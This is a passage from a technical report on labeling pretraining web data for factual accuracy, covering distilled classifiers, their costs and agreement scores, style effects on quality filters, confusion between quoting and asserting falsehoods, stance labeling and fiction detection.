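The student was 50 times faster than its teacher, mostly because its answers were shorter. With the teacher's instructions and answer format, the smaller model was 3.6 times faster. Cutting the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 made it another ten times faster, because a language model produces its answer one token at a time. Leaving out the instructions, which the student no longer needed after training, made it another 1.4 times faster. The short answers contain only label codes, so they give no reasons that an auditor could check.

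### Agreement on page type and on correctness

Hojel and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as reference annotators. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that allows each annotator up to two labels per category and counts one shared label as agreement. The table gives the range of results on two sets of documents, one random and one mostly scientific and technical.

| Category | Three candidate teachers | Student |
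|---|---|---|
| Broad subject | 0.88–0.95 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Document type (two versions) | 0.80–0.91 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Educational level | 0.81–0.89 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Depth of reasoning | 0.67–0.75 | 0.76–0.87 |
| Technical correctness | 0.51–0.61 | 0.72–0.75 |
| Errors in text extraction | 0.53–0.86 | 0.27–0.37 |

Strong models agreed well on whether a page was a tutorial or an advertisement, which was usually clear from the page itself. They agreed much less on whether the page's technical content was correct, which was the label closest to truth and among the hardest to apply consistently.

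The student outscored its teacher, Qwen2.5-32B, on correctness, with 0.72 against 0.52 on the random set and 0.75 against 0.51 on the technical set. A model with 0.5 billion parameters is unlikely to contain more scientific knowledge than one with 32 billion, so something else must explain the difference.

Chance agreement explains part of this. On the technical set, the teacher agreed with the reference models 77% of the time and the student 94%, but the agreement expected by chance also rose, from 55% to 78%. Hojel and colleagues give two reasons why both figures can be high: a few labels may account for most answers, and counting one shared label as agreement is lenient. The improvement remains under kappa, which corrects for chance, but the rise in chance agreement suggests that the student's answers were more uniform or more often included a second label.

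Training can also average out a teacher's random errors. Suppose the reference models label all 100 pages of a certain kind "highly correct", but the teacher labels 25 of them "mostly correct" for no consistent reason. The student cannot predict which 25, so its best guess for every page is "highly correct". The student then agrees with the reference models on all 100 pages, while the teacher agrees with them on only 75.

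The same averaging can make the student mislabel the pages that matter most. Suppose five of the 100 pages contain a serious error, and the teacher detects it because it has learned the relevant fact. If the student hasn't learned that fact and the five pages otherwise look like the rest, its best prediction for them is still "highly correct". It would match a perfect teacher on 95% of the pages but detect none of the errors.

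### What agreement between models leaves unproved

Nobody compared the correctness labels with the facts or with human judgments. Hojel and colleagues asked six people to label 1,150 documents, but only for subject, document type, depth of reasoning and educational level. Kappa was 0.38 to 0.54 between pairs of people, 0.48 to 0.74 between people and two language models, and 0.81 between the two models. Every person agreed more with the models than with the other people. This is a reasonable argument for using models as references in those four categories, but a weaker one for correctness, because models can share a misconception that a specialist would spot.

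Idahl and colleagues give the same warning about their results, because they trained their student models on labels from several leading models and tested them against another, Gemini 3 Pro.

Another way to test the labels is to train a new model on the pages they select. Essential AI built a medical dataset by selecting pages for subject, page type, reasoning and high correctness. A small model trained on it did about as well on five medical benchmarks as one trained on general web data. The clearest gains came after the team also applied DCLM's existing quality classifier, which favors text resembling instructions and explanations. Because the team applied the correctness label together with several others, the experiment cannot isolate that label's effect, but it gives little reason to think the label identified medically accurate pages.

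### Costs and scores of different labelers

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained a small text classifier to label pages as low, medium or high quality. The training labels came from Llama 3.1 70B, which labeled 500,000 English and French documents using six criteria: content accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. Content accuracy was defined as factual reliability and the use of credible sources.

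The largest propella-1 student has 4 billion parameters and labels all 18 properties in one pass. The table shows the estimated cost of running each student on the 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo 3 web pool, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. The projects used different GPUs, so the comparison is rough.

| Student | GPU-hours per million documents | GPU-hours for the pool | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon's quality classifier | 0.43 | 4,200 | $8,400 |
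| Essential-Web's student | 3.8 | 37,000 | $74,000 |
| propella-1, 4 billion parameters | 10.3 | 100,000 | $200,000 |

All three are far below the $2 million estimated earlier for prompting a cheap language model once per page, and the $2 billion for checking each claim with a search. FastText costs even less because it runs on ordinary processors. Verma timed a similarly simple news classifier, which would need less than six minutes on one processor per million documents.

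The price of the labels is therefore a small obstacle, but none of these student classifiers labels truth alone. Gaperon's gives one label for all six criteria together, so a developer cannot recover the judgment about accuracy from it. Good grammar and a clear explanation could offset a false claim on the silver-drop seller's page. The classifier also processes only the first 512 tokens of each document, well under half of a 1,000-word page, and the claim about diabetes might come later.

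The Gaperon classifier copies its teacher imperfectly, with an overall F1 of 0.75. In a test on 10,000 documents, the teacher had labeled 1,462 as low quality, and the classifier gave the same label to 922 of them, a recall of 63%. It rated most of the other 540 as medium quality and 77 as high.

The 4-billion-parameter propella-1 student scored 0.78 for agreement with Gemini 3 Pro on 3,000 documents, averaged over 17 of the 18 properties. This score doesn't measure how well the student detects falsehood, because factual accuracy is not one of the properties. The closest may be commercial bias, which runs from "none" to "pure marketing". It would probably flag the silver-drop seller's page, but also an honest shop's page about bandages. It would miss the sincere believer's forum post because the believer isn't selling anything.

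FastText was much less reliable than a language-model student, even at identifying a page's topic. Hojel and colleagues trained a fastText classifier for programming pages, and it found 25% of pages from chosen programming websites while keeping 6.4% of the crawl. On a similar sample, the Essential-Web student's subject label found 97% while keeping 7.6%. The researchers call their fastText models simple baselines, and more careful training would have helped, but truth is harder to recognise from wording than programming is.

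### Using a larger student on fewer pages

A developer can reduce costs further with a filtering cascade, in which cheap labelers discard most of the corpus before an expensive one processes the rest. The Russian technology company Yandex used this approach to find factual pages for training a language model, as it reports in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

Yandex had a large model label several hundred thousand documents, then trained student models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters on those labels. The two students had similar classification scores but ranked documents differently, especially documents that the larger one scored above 0.8. Adding these documents to a training corpus gave the most consistent benchmark gains. The smaller student had been rejecting valuable pages, which was not apparent from its classification score.

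Running the larger student on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. Yandex instead filtered the corpus with a lightweight classifier on CPUs, then with the smaller student, and ran the larger student on only about 5% of the corpus. This cascade kept about 95% of the relevant documents and used less than a tenth of the compute.

The early stages need low thresholds because a page they discard never reaches the more accurate final labeler. If the first stage passes 98% of the relevant pages, and the second passes 97% of those, 95% of the relevant pages reach the final labeler. Yandex measured how much filters can lose by looking up web pages that helped to answer its benchmark questions. Of these pages, 41% had never entered the raw corpus, and filters had discarded another 24%.

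The cascade selected pages for useful factual content, which isn't necessarily true. Yandex wanted text that would teach a model more facts, and a page with the wrong year for the founding of Saint Petersburg can look just as factual as one with the right year. The improvement on factual benchmarks suggests that the selected pages were generally accurate, since a model that learned mostly wrong answers would have scored worse. But it doesn't establish that the student could tell a false page from a true one.

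### The same content in Wikipedia's style

If a classifier judges pages partly by style, rewriting a page in a different style should change its score even when the facts stay the same. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested this on the classifier used to filter FineWeb-Edu, a widely used pretraining dataset. A large model had rated a sample of pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and the classifier had learned to reproduce those ratings. It reads at most 512 tokens, and the usual threshold for keeping a page is 3.

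A language model rewrote 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information and change only the presentation. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. In a separate test, the average rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

According to the paper's abstract, the rewriting would reverse the classifier's decision on about 7% of documents and let them into the corpus. In the detailed results, the rate is 6% for FineWeb-Edu at the usual threshold, and 5% and just over 7% for two similar classifiers from Nvidia. Six percent of 9.7 billion documents is about 580 million.

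Some of these reversals may be reasonable, because a better-organised page can be more educational. The rewriting model may also have added or lost information. But a truth label should not change with style, since a false claim about silver drops is still false when written like an encyclopedia entry. The seller could also deliberately use a language model to rewrite the page and get it past the filter.

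Some of the inflation in the scores came from the teacher. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had people rate 100 documents by the teacher's criteria, with three raters per document. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a language model used in the same way as the original teacher. The researchers had chosen the documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages. Still, a student trained on inflated scores will produce inflated scores too.

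### What a student can know about truth

A student classifier has no search results, so it has to base its label on the page itself, facts it learned in pretraining, or patterns in the teacher's labels.

A page's own text sometimes shows that it contains an error. A page that gives silver's atomic number as 47 in one paragraph and 74 in another must be wrong somewhere. But most false pages are consistent enough to pass a check for contradictions.

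Facts learned in pretraining help more, and larger student models usually retain more of them. A student with 4 or 8 billion parameters might recognise common medical myths that a much smaller one would not. But a larger model is a poor substitute for access to evidence. When Yandex compared two models on short factual questions, the smaller one with search did substantially better than the larger one without it.

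Distillation mainly teaches the student how the teacher uses its labels. Essential AI trained its student to predict only the labels, not the text of the documents, so the student is unlikely to have learned much science along the way. Qwen2.5-14B, which is 28 times larger than the student but was not trained on the labels, scored only 0.25 to 0.30 for technical correctness. The student probably did better because it had learned which kinds of page usually receive which label.

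A student can learn that a particular claim is false if the claim appears often enough in the labeled sample. After training on hundreds of labeled pages that say silver treats diabetes, it may learn to mark new pages that make the same claim as false. For an unfamiliar claim, it can only estimate how often the teacher marks similar pages false. If the teacher marked 70% of pages selling herbal remedies false, a well-trained student would give a page selling a new herbal remedy a score of about 0.7, whether or not the remedy works.

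A better teacher does not remove this limit. At the earlier estimate of $0.21 per page, a teacher that searches for evidence on every claim could label 500,000 pages for about $105,000. Its labels would be more accurate, but they would depend on evidence that isn't in the student's input. Training on them would improve the student's estimate of how often herbal remedy pages are false, but not its ability to distinguish the false pages from the true ones.

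Such estimates are still useful for deciding which pages to check. Students identify subjects and page types reliably, so a student could select pages that sell health products for a judge with search to check. If it selected one page in 1,000 from the Olmo 3 pool, checking those 9.7 million pages would cost about $2 million, and the remaining pages would stay unlabeled.

### A test with matched pages

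The tests described above compare labels on different pages, so a student can do well in them by recognising kinds of page. To find out whether it detects falsehood, a developer can change one fact on a page and keep everything else the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did the reverse, changing a page's style and keeping its content.

Each pair starts with a real page and a central claim that a specialist can verify. An editor writes a second version with the same length, tone and layout, but changes the claim from true to false or from false to true. Half of the pairs should start from true pages and half from false ones, or the student classifier might detect signs of editing instead of falsehood. For the same reason, a language model should lightly rephrase both versions. The specialist then confirms that only one version is false and that the edit has not made the second version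 contradict itself.

Words should also appear equally often in true and false claims. In the following four claims, each substance and each disease appears once in a true claim and once in a false one.

| | Scurvy | Malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin C treats it | True | False |
| Quinine treats it | False | True |

A classifier that adds up a weight for each word cannot label all four claims correctly. Let *v*, *q*, *s* and *m* be the weights for vitamin C, quinine, scurvy and malaria. The two true claims together score (*v* + *s*) + (*q* + *m*), and the two false claims together score (*v* + *m*) + (*q* + *s*). These totals are equal, so no threshold can have both false claims above it and both true claims below it. The classifier also has to use which substance is paired with which disease.

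The developer should also write each version in more than one style. Suppose a student simply marks every page in a sales style as false:

| Version | Correct label | Student's label |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic style, vitamin C treats scurvy | True | True |
| Encyclopedic style, vitamin C treats malaria | False | True |
| Sales style, vitamin C treats scurvy | True | False |
| Sales style, vitamin C treats malaria | False | False |

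The student labels half of the versions correctly, but never both versions in a pair. On an ordinary test set where 90% of the false pages were in a sales style and 90% of the true pages were not, it would be 90% accurate.

Two results are worth reporting: how often the student gives the false version a higher falsehood score than the true one, and how often it labels both versions correctly at the threshold the developer plans to use. Guessing gives 50% on the first measure, and with 1,000 independent pairs the margin of error is about three percentage points. The second measure is useful because a student might rank most pairs correctly and still put both versions on the same side of the threshold.

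The claims in the test must not appear in the labeled sample, or the student could repeat a verdict it had memorised. The test claims should range from well-known facts to obscure ones, and include common misconceptions and events after the student's pretraining. A student that judges claims about vitamin C correctly may misjudge claims about a recent drug trial, and an average score over all the pairs would hide this.

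Running the same pairs through the teacher, with and without search, would show where the errors come from. Suppose the teacher ranks 90% of pairs correctly with search and 75% without it, while the student gets 55%. The 15-point drop would come from losing the evidence that search provides, and the further 20-point drop from replacing the teacher with the student. More labels of the same kind probably wouldn't shrink either drop much. If the teacher also scored close to 50%, the developer would need to replace it before training another student.

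## What happens to text that quotes, reports or debunks a falsehood?

A student classifier that has learned to flag pages making a false claim about silver and diabetes may also flag an article that debunks the claim, because the two share so many words. Better fact-checking would not correct this mistake, because both pages contain the same false claim and the difference is whether the writer asserts it.

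### One claim in five sentences

An author who puts the silver-drops claim on a page may be using it to assert something or only mentioning it:

| Sentence | What the author does with the claim | Is the author committed to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Silver drops cure diabetes. | Asserts it | Yes |
| The seller said, "Silver drops cure diabetes." | Quotes it neutrally | No |
| The seller insists, without offering evidence, that silver drops cure diabetes. | Attributes it with doubt | No |
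| It is not true that silver drops cure diabetes. | Denies it | No, the author is committed to the opposite |
| Do silver drops cure diabetes? | Asks about it | No |

The denial and the question use the words without asserting them, so some philosophers would not call them mentions. A labeler should still treat them like the quotation, because neither writer claims that the drops work.

Mentioning a claim is separate from endorsing it, and both are separate from whether the claim is true. Someone can quote a false claim and endorse it: "As my doctor rightly says, 'silver drops cure diabetes'." Someone can also mention a true claim to reject it: "Drug companies spread the lie that silver drops do nothing for diabetes." Both authors tell readers that the drops work, so a labeler that accepted every page that mentions a claim would accept two falsehoods.

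A single verb often determines whether the author is committed to a claim. The author is committed to the claim in "The trial showed that silver drops cure diabetes" but not in "The seller said that silver drops cure diabetes." *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) says that earlier research on such verbs examined whether a reader can infer the claim from the report.

### How often labelers flag rebuttals

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) first measured this problem in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. They collected 1,826 pairs, each with a harmful statement and a reply opposing it. Some pairs contained hate speech, with replies written by experts. The others contained social media misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines, with replies from other users and recruited volunteers. In one pair, a post called the vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and the reply repeated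 that phrase to say it was inaccurate.

The researchers had language models classify whether a text used or mentioned harmful language and, in a separate task, whether it was misinformation (or hate speech). The table shows the results for misinformation.

| Labeler | Mentions taken for uses | Rebuttals flagged as misinformation | False posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 10.2% | 8.0% |
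| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.1% | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 34.4% | 26.1% | 19.4% |
| Older fake-news classifier (RoBERTa) | Not tested | 97.9% | 5.1% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's 8.1% looks good only because the model labeled most texts as mentions, including half of the real uses. The older classifier flagged nearly everything, much as DistilBERT did in Verma's tests on unfamiliar news topics. On hate speech, GPT-4 mistook 20.0% of mentions for uses and flagged 8.9% of the replies as hateful.

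Gligorić and colleagues then checked whether the errors in the two tasks were connected. Across both subjects, GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies it mistook for uses, but only 4.5% of those it recognised as mentions. This does not prove that one error leads to the other, because an unclear reply could cause both.

Whether GPT-4 flagged a rebuttal also depended on its wording. Words such as "vaccine", "mRNA" and "please" were more common in the rebuttals it flagged, while "fake", "lying" and "misleading" were more common in those it accepted. The model apparently handled angry rebuttals better than polite explanations of how vaccines work, which is unfortunate because the explanations are probably more useful in a pretraining corpus.

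Some of the dataset's labels look doubtful too. One post labeled as misinformation reports that South Africa's chief justice called the vaccine satanic, but its author then describes such ideas as delusions and so seems to reject the claim. Two annotators checked 160 of the statements and found none mislabeled, so such cases may be rare.

### Explaining the distinction in the prompt

Gligorić and colleagues also tried a longer prompt, in which they defined use and mention, stated that mentioning misinformation does not make a text misinformation, gave examples and told the model to reason step by step. With this prompt, GPT-4 flagged 4.2% of rebuttals, down from 10.2%, and caught 89.6% of false posts, down from 92.0%. Because only the prompt changed, this result is better evidence that confusion between use and mention causes some of the false positives than the earlier comparison was.

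The longer prompt wrongly flags six fewer of every 100 rebuttals but misses 2.4 more of every 100 false posts. If sparing a rebuttal matters as much as catching a false post, the longer prompt is the better choice once there are more than about 40 rebuttals for every 100 false posts. A developer who puts more weight on sparing rebuttals could accept a lower ratio.

The same prompt worked less well with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It reduced flagged rebuttals by 73%, but also reduced the false posts caught by 27%. The weaker model seems to have become less likely to flag anything.

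### Do newer models still make this mistake?

More detailed definitions of hate speech did not reliably help three fairly small models in one experiment. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, gave the models definitions with different amounts of detail and tested them on material that included HateCheck, a collection of short sentences, some of which are replies condemning hate speech. In some cases the more detailed definitions mainly reduced false positives, in others they reduced false negatives, and the effect varied between models.

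Models from 2026 do well on the same collection. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models suitable for large labeling jobs, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful and on acceptable sentences, was between 0.953 and 0.966, so no model flagged more than 9.4% of the acceptable sentences. The rate for quotations alone could be higher, but Wang and Song traced differences in over-flagging between groups mainly to reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, rather than to mentions in general.

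In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) tested models on 163 matched pairs of sentences in a mixture of Hindi and English. In 72 of the pairs, both sentences contained the same slur, but one used it and the other condemned it. On those 72 pairs, the best simple classifier labeled 93% of individual sentences correctly, but it labeled both sentences correctly in only 82% of pairs. A leading language model labeled everything correctly, but it had helped write the test.

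That perfect score does not reflect a disagreement about neutral reports. The paper's main example of a slur in use is "She was called [slur]", which could equally be a report of someone else's insult. The language model gave the expected label for such sentences but marked two of the sentence patterns as borderline because they report a slur without condemning it. Neutral reports like these are common on news pages and are harder to classify than clear condemnations.

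Mistaking reports of errors for errors can also mislead researchers. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, studied teams of three AI agents planning a trip, where the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A language-model judge flagged every statement that contradicted the facts, and its error rate nearly doubled when the agents could read one another's messages. Rodrigues had concluded from similar earlier runs that errors were spreading between agents.

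Rodrigues then had three other models relabel each fact in the saved messages, separating wrong details that an agent asserted from those it only attributed to someone else. Each figure below is an average share of the six facts that the judges checked in every message.

| | Agents work separately | Agents read all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and asserted | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Wrong but only attributed | 14.8% | 36.9% |
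| Total | 27.3% | 47.3% |
| Original judge's error rate | 28.9% | 55.4% |

Almost all of the increase came from agents reporting the booking agent's mistake. The new judges read 50 messages from the other two agents and found that 49 attributed the wrong destination to someone else and none asserted it. Rodrigues withdrew the earlier conclusion.

The three judges agreed well on what the agents had asserted (kappa = 0.763), but people have not yet checked their labels. Some cases are hard to classify, such as the line "Destination: Lisbon, Portugal (per Booking Agent)" in a planner's own summary. In a later check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a small increase in asserted errors when Rodrigues reworded the prompt. Even so, the original judge's mistake came mainly from the question it was given. A developer who asks a capable model only whether a page contains false statements should expect it to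 count quoted falsehoods too.

### Why web pages are harder than short posts

A short reply usually states a false claim and rebuts it within a sentence or two, but a news article may describe a miracle cure for several paragraphs before a doctor contradicts it. Gaperon's quality classifier reads only the first 512 tokens of a page, and a truth classifier with the same limit would often miss the rebuttal. Reading further helped a little in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), where doubling a harmful-content classifier's limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised its F1 from 0.83 to 0.85.

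Some labelers split a long page into chunks and score each one separately. Mendu and colleagues did this to test Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, on web pages. They used 500-character chunks, gave each page its highest chunk score, and set the threshold at 0.4. If a falsehood detector worked this way, a fact-check with one chunk of quotation that scored 0.9 and five chunks of rebuttal that scored 0.1 would score 0.9, and adding more rebuttal wouldn't lower the score. Averaging the chunks would bring the fact-check down to 0.23, below the threshold, but it would do the same for a long, accurate page about silver that ends with a sales pitch for silver drops.

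Quotation marks are a poor guide to whether a text is quoting someone else's claim. The error rates that Gligorić and colleagues report imply that only about 2% of the misinformation rebuttals contained any. GPT-4 misclassified 25% of those as misinformation, compared with 9.8% of the rest, possibly because people quote the most extreme wording exactly. Web pages often mark long quotations with indentation or a coloured box, and extracting the text can remove this formatting.

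Some authors also quote false claims to endorse them. The silver-drop seller could fill a page with customer testimonials, such as "My diabetes was gone in a week", and never make a medical claim directly. The page would still be deceptive, because the seller chose the quotations to make readers believe them. Gligorić and colleagues warn that their remedy could let through harmful text that imitates a rebuttal.

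### Labeling stance and speaker

Stance detection labels a text's position on a particular claim, commonly as support, deny, query or comment. It could identify which pages found by claim matching endorse the claim.

*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a three-label version on 900 Reddit comments about three claims that PolitiFact had rated mostly false or worse, including the claim that a billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California. The labels were for comments that spread the claim, corrected it or did neither. Agreement between two annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.752.

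| Model | F1 for comments that correct the claim | F1 for comments that spread it | Average over all three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on labeled comments | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

Seven of the nine models tested detected corrections more reliably than comments that spread the claim. Corrections tend to cite evidence or openly contradict the claim, while belief in it is often implicit.

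RoBERTa's lead is less impressive because the model trained on other comments about the same three claims, whereas a web labeler would constantly encounter new claims. The prompted models were also given vague labels such as "spreads misinformation". With descriptions written for each claim, Sonnet's average rose to about 0.57. The annotators' guidelines counted political anger and ridicule as signs of belief, although neither necessarily commits a writer to the claim, so some answers counted as model errors may be defensible.

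Attribution extraction identifies who made each statement. Event factuality labeling adds how firmly each speaker, including the author, presents an event as real. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) illustrates both with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The company presents the phase-out as a fact. The author presents it as a fact that the company said this, but takes no position on whether the phase-out is happening.

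Murzaku and Rambow tested seven language models on news text with labels of this kind. A model had to identify the event, the source and the source's degree of belief exactly. The best F1 was 78.9% for the author's beliefs but only 25.3% for those of people and organisations in the text. Among 326 errors the researchers categorised from the model that scored 25.3%, the largest group, 123, involved the wrong source. Often the model named the author instead of the person quoted, which would attribute a claim to a newspaper that had only quoted it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

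### Separating topic from intent

Mendu and colleagues labeled a whole corpus for five kinds of harm. One of these, "ideological harm", includes misinformation, political radicalisation and bias. For each kind, a page is labeled safe, topical if it discusses the harmful subject neutrally or critically, or toxic if it promotes it. A BBC Earth article on why some people believe the Earth is flat is topical, while a page spreading health disinformation is toxic.

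These labels depend on what a page promotes, which a labeler can see, rather than on what its author believes. A sincere post recommending silver drops would therefore get the same label as the seller's page.

The researchers wrote a prompt for GPT-4o and applied it to three million pages from three web datasets. The table shows the results for ideological harm.

| Dataset | Toxic | Topical | Toxic share of the two |
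|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 0.7% | 22% |
| C4 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 24% |
| FineWeb | 0.6% | 2.1% | 22% |

By these estimates, a labeler that recognised the subject perfectly but could not tell discussion from promotion would have a precision of less than 25%, because more than three-quarters of the pages it flagged would be journalism, research or criticism. The true precision might be somewhat higher, because the prompt misses many toxic pages.

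On 491 pages that two experts had labeled, the prompt had 80% precision and 57% recall for toxic ideological pages. Mendu and colleagues then trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on the prompt's labels. Measured against those labels, HarmFormer had 64% precision and 57% recall for ideological harm. Most of its false positives, across all five kinds of harm, were pages that only reported a harmful event or statement. The prompt had made the same mistake, so HarmFormer had partly learned it from the prompt's labels.

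Still, detecting whether an author promotes or rejects a claim is a more promising task for a student classifier than judging whether the claim is true. The evidence is usually in the text, so better labels and a longer reading limit could both help.

*BingoGuard* (2025), which describes tools for moderating content, uses four levels of risk instead. It puts news and educational discussion of misinformation at level 1, objective discussion that readers might misinterpret at level 2, and support for misinformation at levels 3 and 4. The extra levels make room for borderline pages, but they combine the author's stance and the amount of harm in one scale, so a page that endorses a minor myth could fit level 3 or level 4.

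### One fact-check article, labeled three ways

Suppose a newspaper publishes this article about silver drops. Passage B was an indented quotation on the original page, but text extraction removed the indentation.

| Passage | Text |
|---|---|
| A | A popular video promotes silver drops as a cure for diabetes. Its narrator, who sells the drops, makes this case: |
| B | The drops repair the pancreas within a week. Doctors hide this because insulin is so profitable. |
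| C | No clinical trial supports the treatment, three diabetes specialists told us. Silver can also turn the skin permanently grey. |
| D | Our verdict: false. |

When each document gets one label, the correct label here is "acceptable", because the newspaper asserts nothing false. A labeler that reads the whole article could get this right, but one that stops after passage B would probably choose "false". The single label also doesn't record that the page contains false claims, which a developer might want to know.

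A labeler that sees each passage alone would reasonably accept A and C and mark B as false. It couldn't usefully label D, which doesn't say what is false. If the developer removes every page with a false passage, the whole fact-check disappears. Deleting only passage B, as *CORTEX* does with low-scoring sentences, leaves the rebuttal but removes the argument it answers.

**By claim, with speaker and stance.** Here the labeler reads the whole article and fills in a row for each claim.

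| Claim | Speaker | Newspaper's stance | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The video promotes the drops as a cure | Newspaper | Asserts | Yes |
| Silver drops cure diabetes | Seller | Denies | No |
| The drops repair the pancreas within a week | Seller | Denies by implication | No |
| Doctors hide the cure for profit | Seller | None | No |
| No clinical trial supports the treatment | Specialists | Endorses | Yes |
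| Silver can turn the skin grey | Newspaper | Asserts | Yes |

The developer can then flag a page if its author asserts or endorses a false claim, or denies a true one. The newspaper does none of these things, so its article stays. The rule would flag the seller's product page, the page of testimonials (if the labeler recognises the endorsement) and the post that calls the truth about silver drops a lie.

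The table also shows that the newspaper never answers the accusation against doctors. A developer worried that a model might learn a quoted falsehood, even from text that rejects it, could search for rows like that one.

Producing the first three columns would be fairly cheap. At the prices used earlier, a model that read a 1,000-word page and wrote 40 tokens for each of 20 claims would cost about $0.0005 per page, or $5 million for the Olmo 3 web pool. Checking whether the claims are true would cost far more.

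One wrong entry can still reverse the outcome. The rule flags the fact-check as false if the labeler names the newspaper as the speaker of the pancreas claim and records its stance as "asserts". Murzaku and Rambow saw this kind of speaker error most often.

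## Can a labeler tell fiction, satire and sarcasm from deception?

Novelists, satirists and sarcastic commenters write false sentences in their own voice, but they aren't deceiving anyone, because they expect readers to understand that they don't mean what they write. When a newspaper quotes the silver-drop seller, a labeler can look for the speaker's name or the reporter's denial, but a novelist who writes that the drops cured a duchess may provide neither.

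Readers work this out from different clues:

| Kind of text | Example | Usual clue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | "Dr Finch gave the duchess silver drops, and by morning her diabetes was gone." | Genre and setting: a book cover, a story archive, an invented world |
| Satire | "Nation's pancreases resign after silver drops make them redundant" | The publisher's name and the absurdity of the story |
| Sarcasm | "Silver drops cured my diabetes. My doctor must be furious." | What the writer and readers already know about each other and the subject |

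Many of these clues are lost when a pipeline extracts a page's text. The comment about the furious doctor could be sarcastic or sincere, and a labeler might be able to tell which only from the rest of the thread.

Scholars have long disagreed about how much a text's wording can show that it is fiction. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, contrast the philosopher John Searle, who explained fiction by what its authors do, with Ann Banfield, who looked for grammatical features that set it apart. If Searle was right, the same passage could be fiction in one context and a report in another.

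### Telling novels from non-fiction

Most novels are easy to recognise. Piper and Zhou (2024), in *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, counted how often each text used words from 40 broad categories, such as verbs of perception and nouns for body parts. They used those counts to train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

| Fiction | Non-fiction | F1 |
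|---|---|---|
| Books published since 2001 | Books from the same period | 0.97 |
| First-person novels | Memoirs | 0.96 |
| Single pages from older library books | Single pages from older library books | 0.89 |
| Fan fiction | Books published since 2001 | 0.996 |

Novelists write more about people's bodies and what people see and touch. This signal is detectable even in short passages. A separate neural classifier scored 0.80 on single sentences and 0.90 on five-sentence passages.

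The fan fiction result is less impressive than it looks, because that test had 9,948 stories and only 627 non-fiction books. If the F1 is for the fiction class, a classifier that labeled everything fiction would score 0.97. The single-page results are a better guide to performance on web text, because the pages are short and the two classes were the same size.

In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) reached 98% accuracy on Norwegian books with another simple classifier. Earlier methods did less well. The classifier in *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction* (2010) recognised 74% of novels and 69% of news stories.

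A developer can also give a language model a definition of fiction and ask it to apply the label. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) used this method to find stories in 573,000 English conversations with a chatbot, for almost $1,000. The model's labels scored between 0.94 and 0.97 when checked. The definition included anything "not grounded in real-world facts", which suits conversations in which people ask for stories, but in a web corpus it would wrongly cover the silver-drop seller's page too.

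### Genre labels on ordinary web pages

A web page can also be an advert, a recipe, a forum thread or several of these at once. For *The GINCO Training Dataset for Web Genre Identification* (Kuzman, Rupnik and Ljubešić, 2022), two annotators sorted 1,002 randomly chosen Slovenian web texts into 24 genres. They fully agreed on the main genre of 73% of the texts and partly agreed on another 19%, for example when one annotator's first choice was the other's second. They disagreed completely on the remaining 8%, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71.

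Kuzman and colleagues designed their labels to be easy to agree on. CORE, an earlier English collection, had four annotators per document, and for 31% of documents fewer than three of them agreed on even the broad category. Strong language models agreed more on document type in the Essential-Web tests, though under a more lenient measure.

The best classifier trained on GINCO chose the right genre for 63% of texts with 21 labels and 70% with 12. FastText, which needs very little compute, got about 35% right. The training set had only about 600 texts, so more data would probably help. But teaching the classifier about literature would take far more, because drama and verse each had fewer than five examples in the whole collection. The researchers merged both into "Other", and in the 12-label version they also moved prose fiction there.

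Larger projects have a similar gap. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a web corpus in which a classifier labeled every document by register, which is similar to genre. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) lists the nine main registers, which include "Lyrical" for songs and poems and "Narrative" for news and blogs, but none for fiction. A short story would probably be labeled "Narrative", along with the news reports that a truth labeler most needs to separate it from.

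Because fiction is rare on the web, precision would also be low. Suppose 1% of web pages are fiction, and a classifier finds 89% of them but wrongly flags 11% of the rest, close to Piper and Zhou's result for single pages. Only about 8% of the pages it flags would be fiction. Many of the others would probably be travel blogs, memoirs and other true stories about people.

### Stories that look like records

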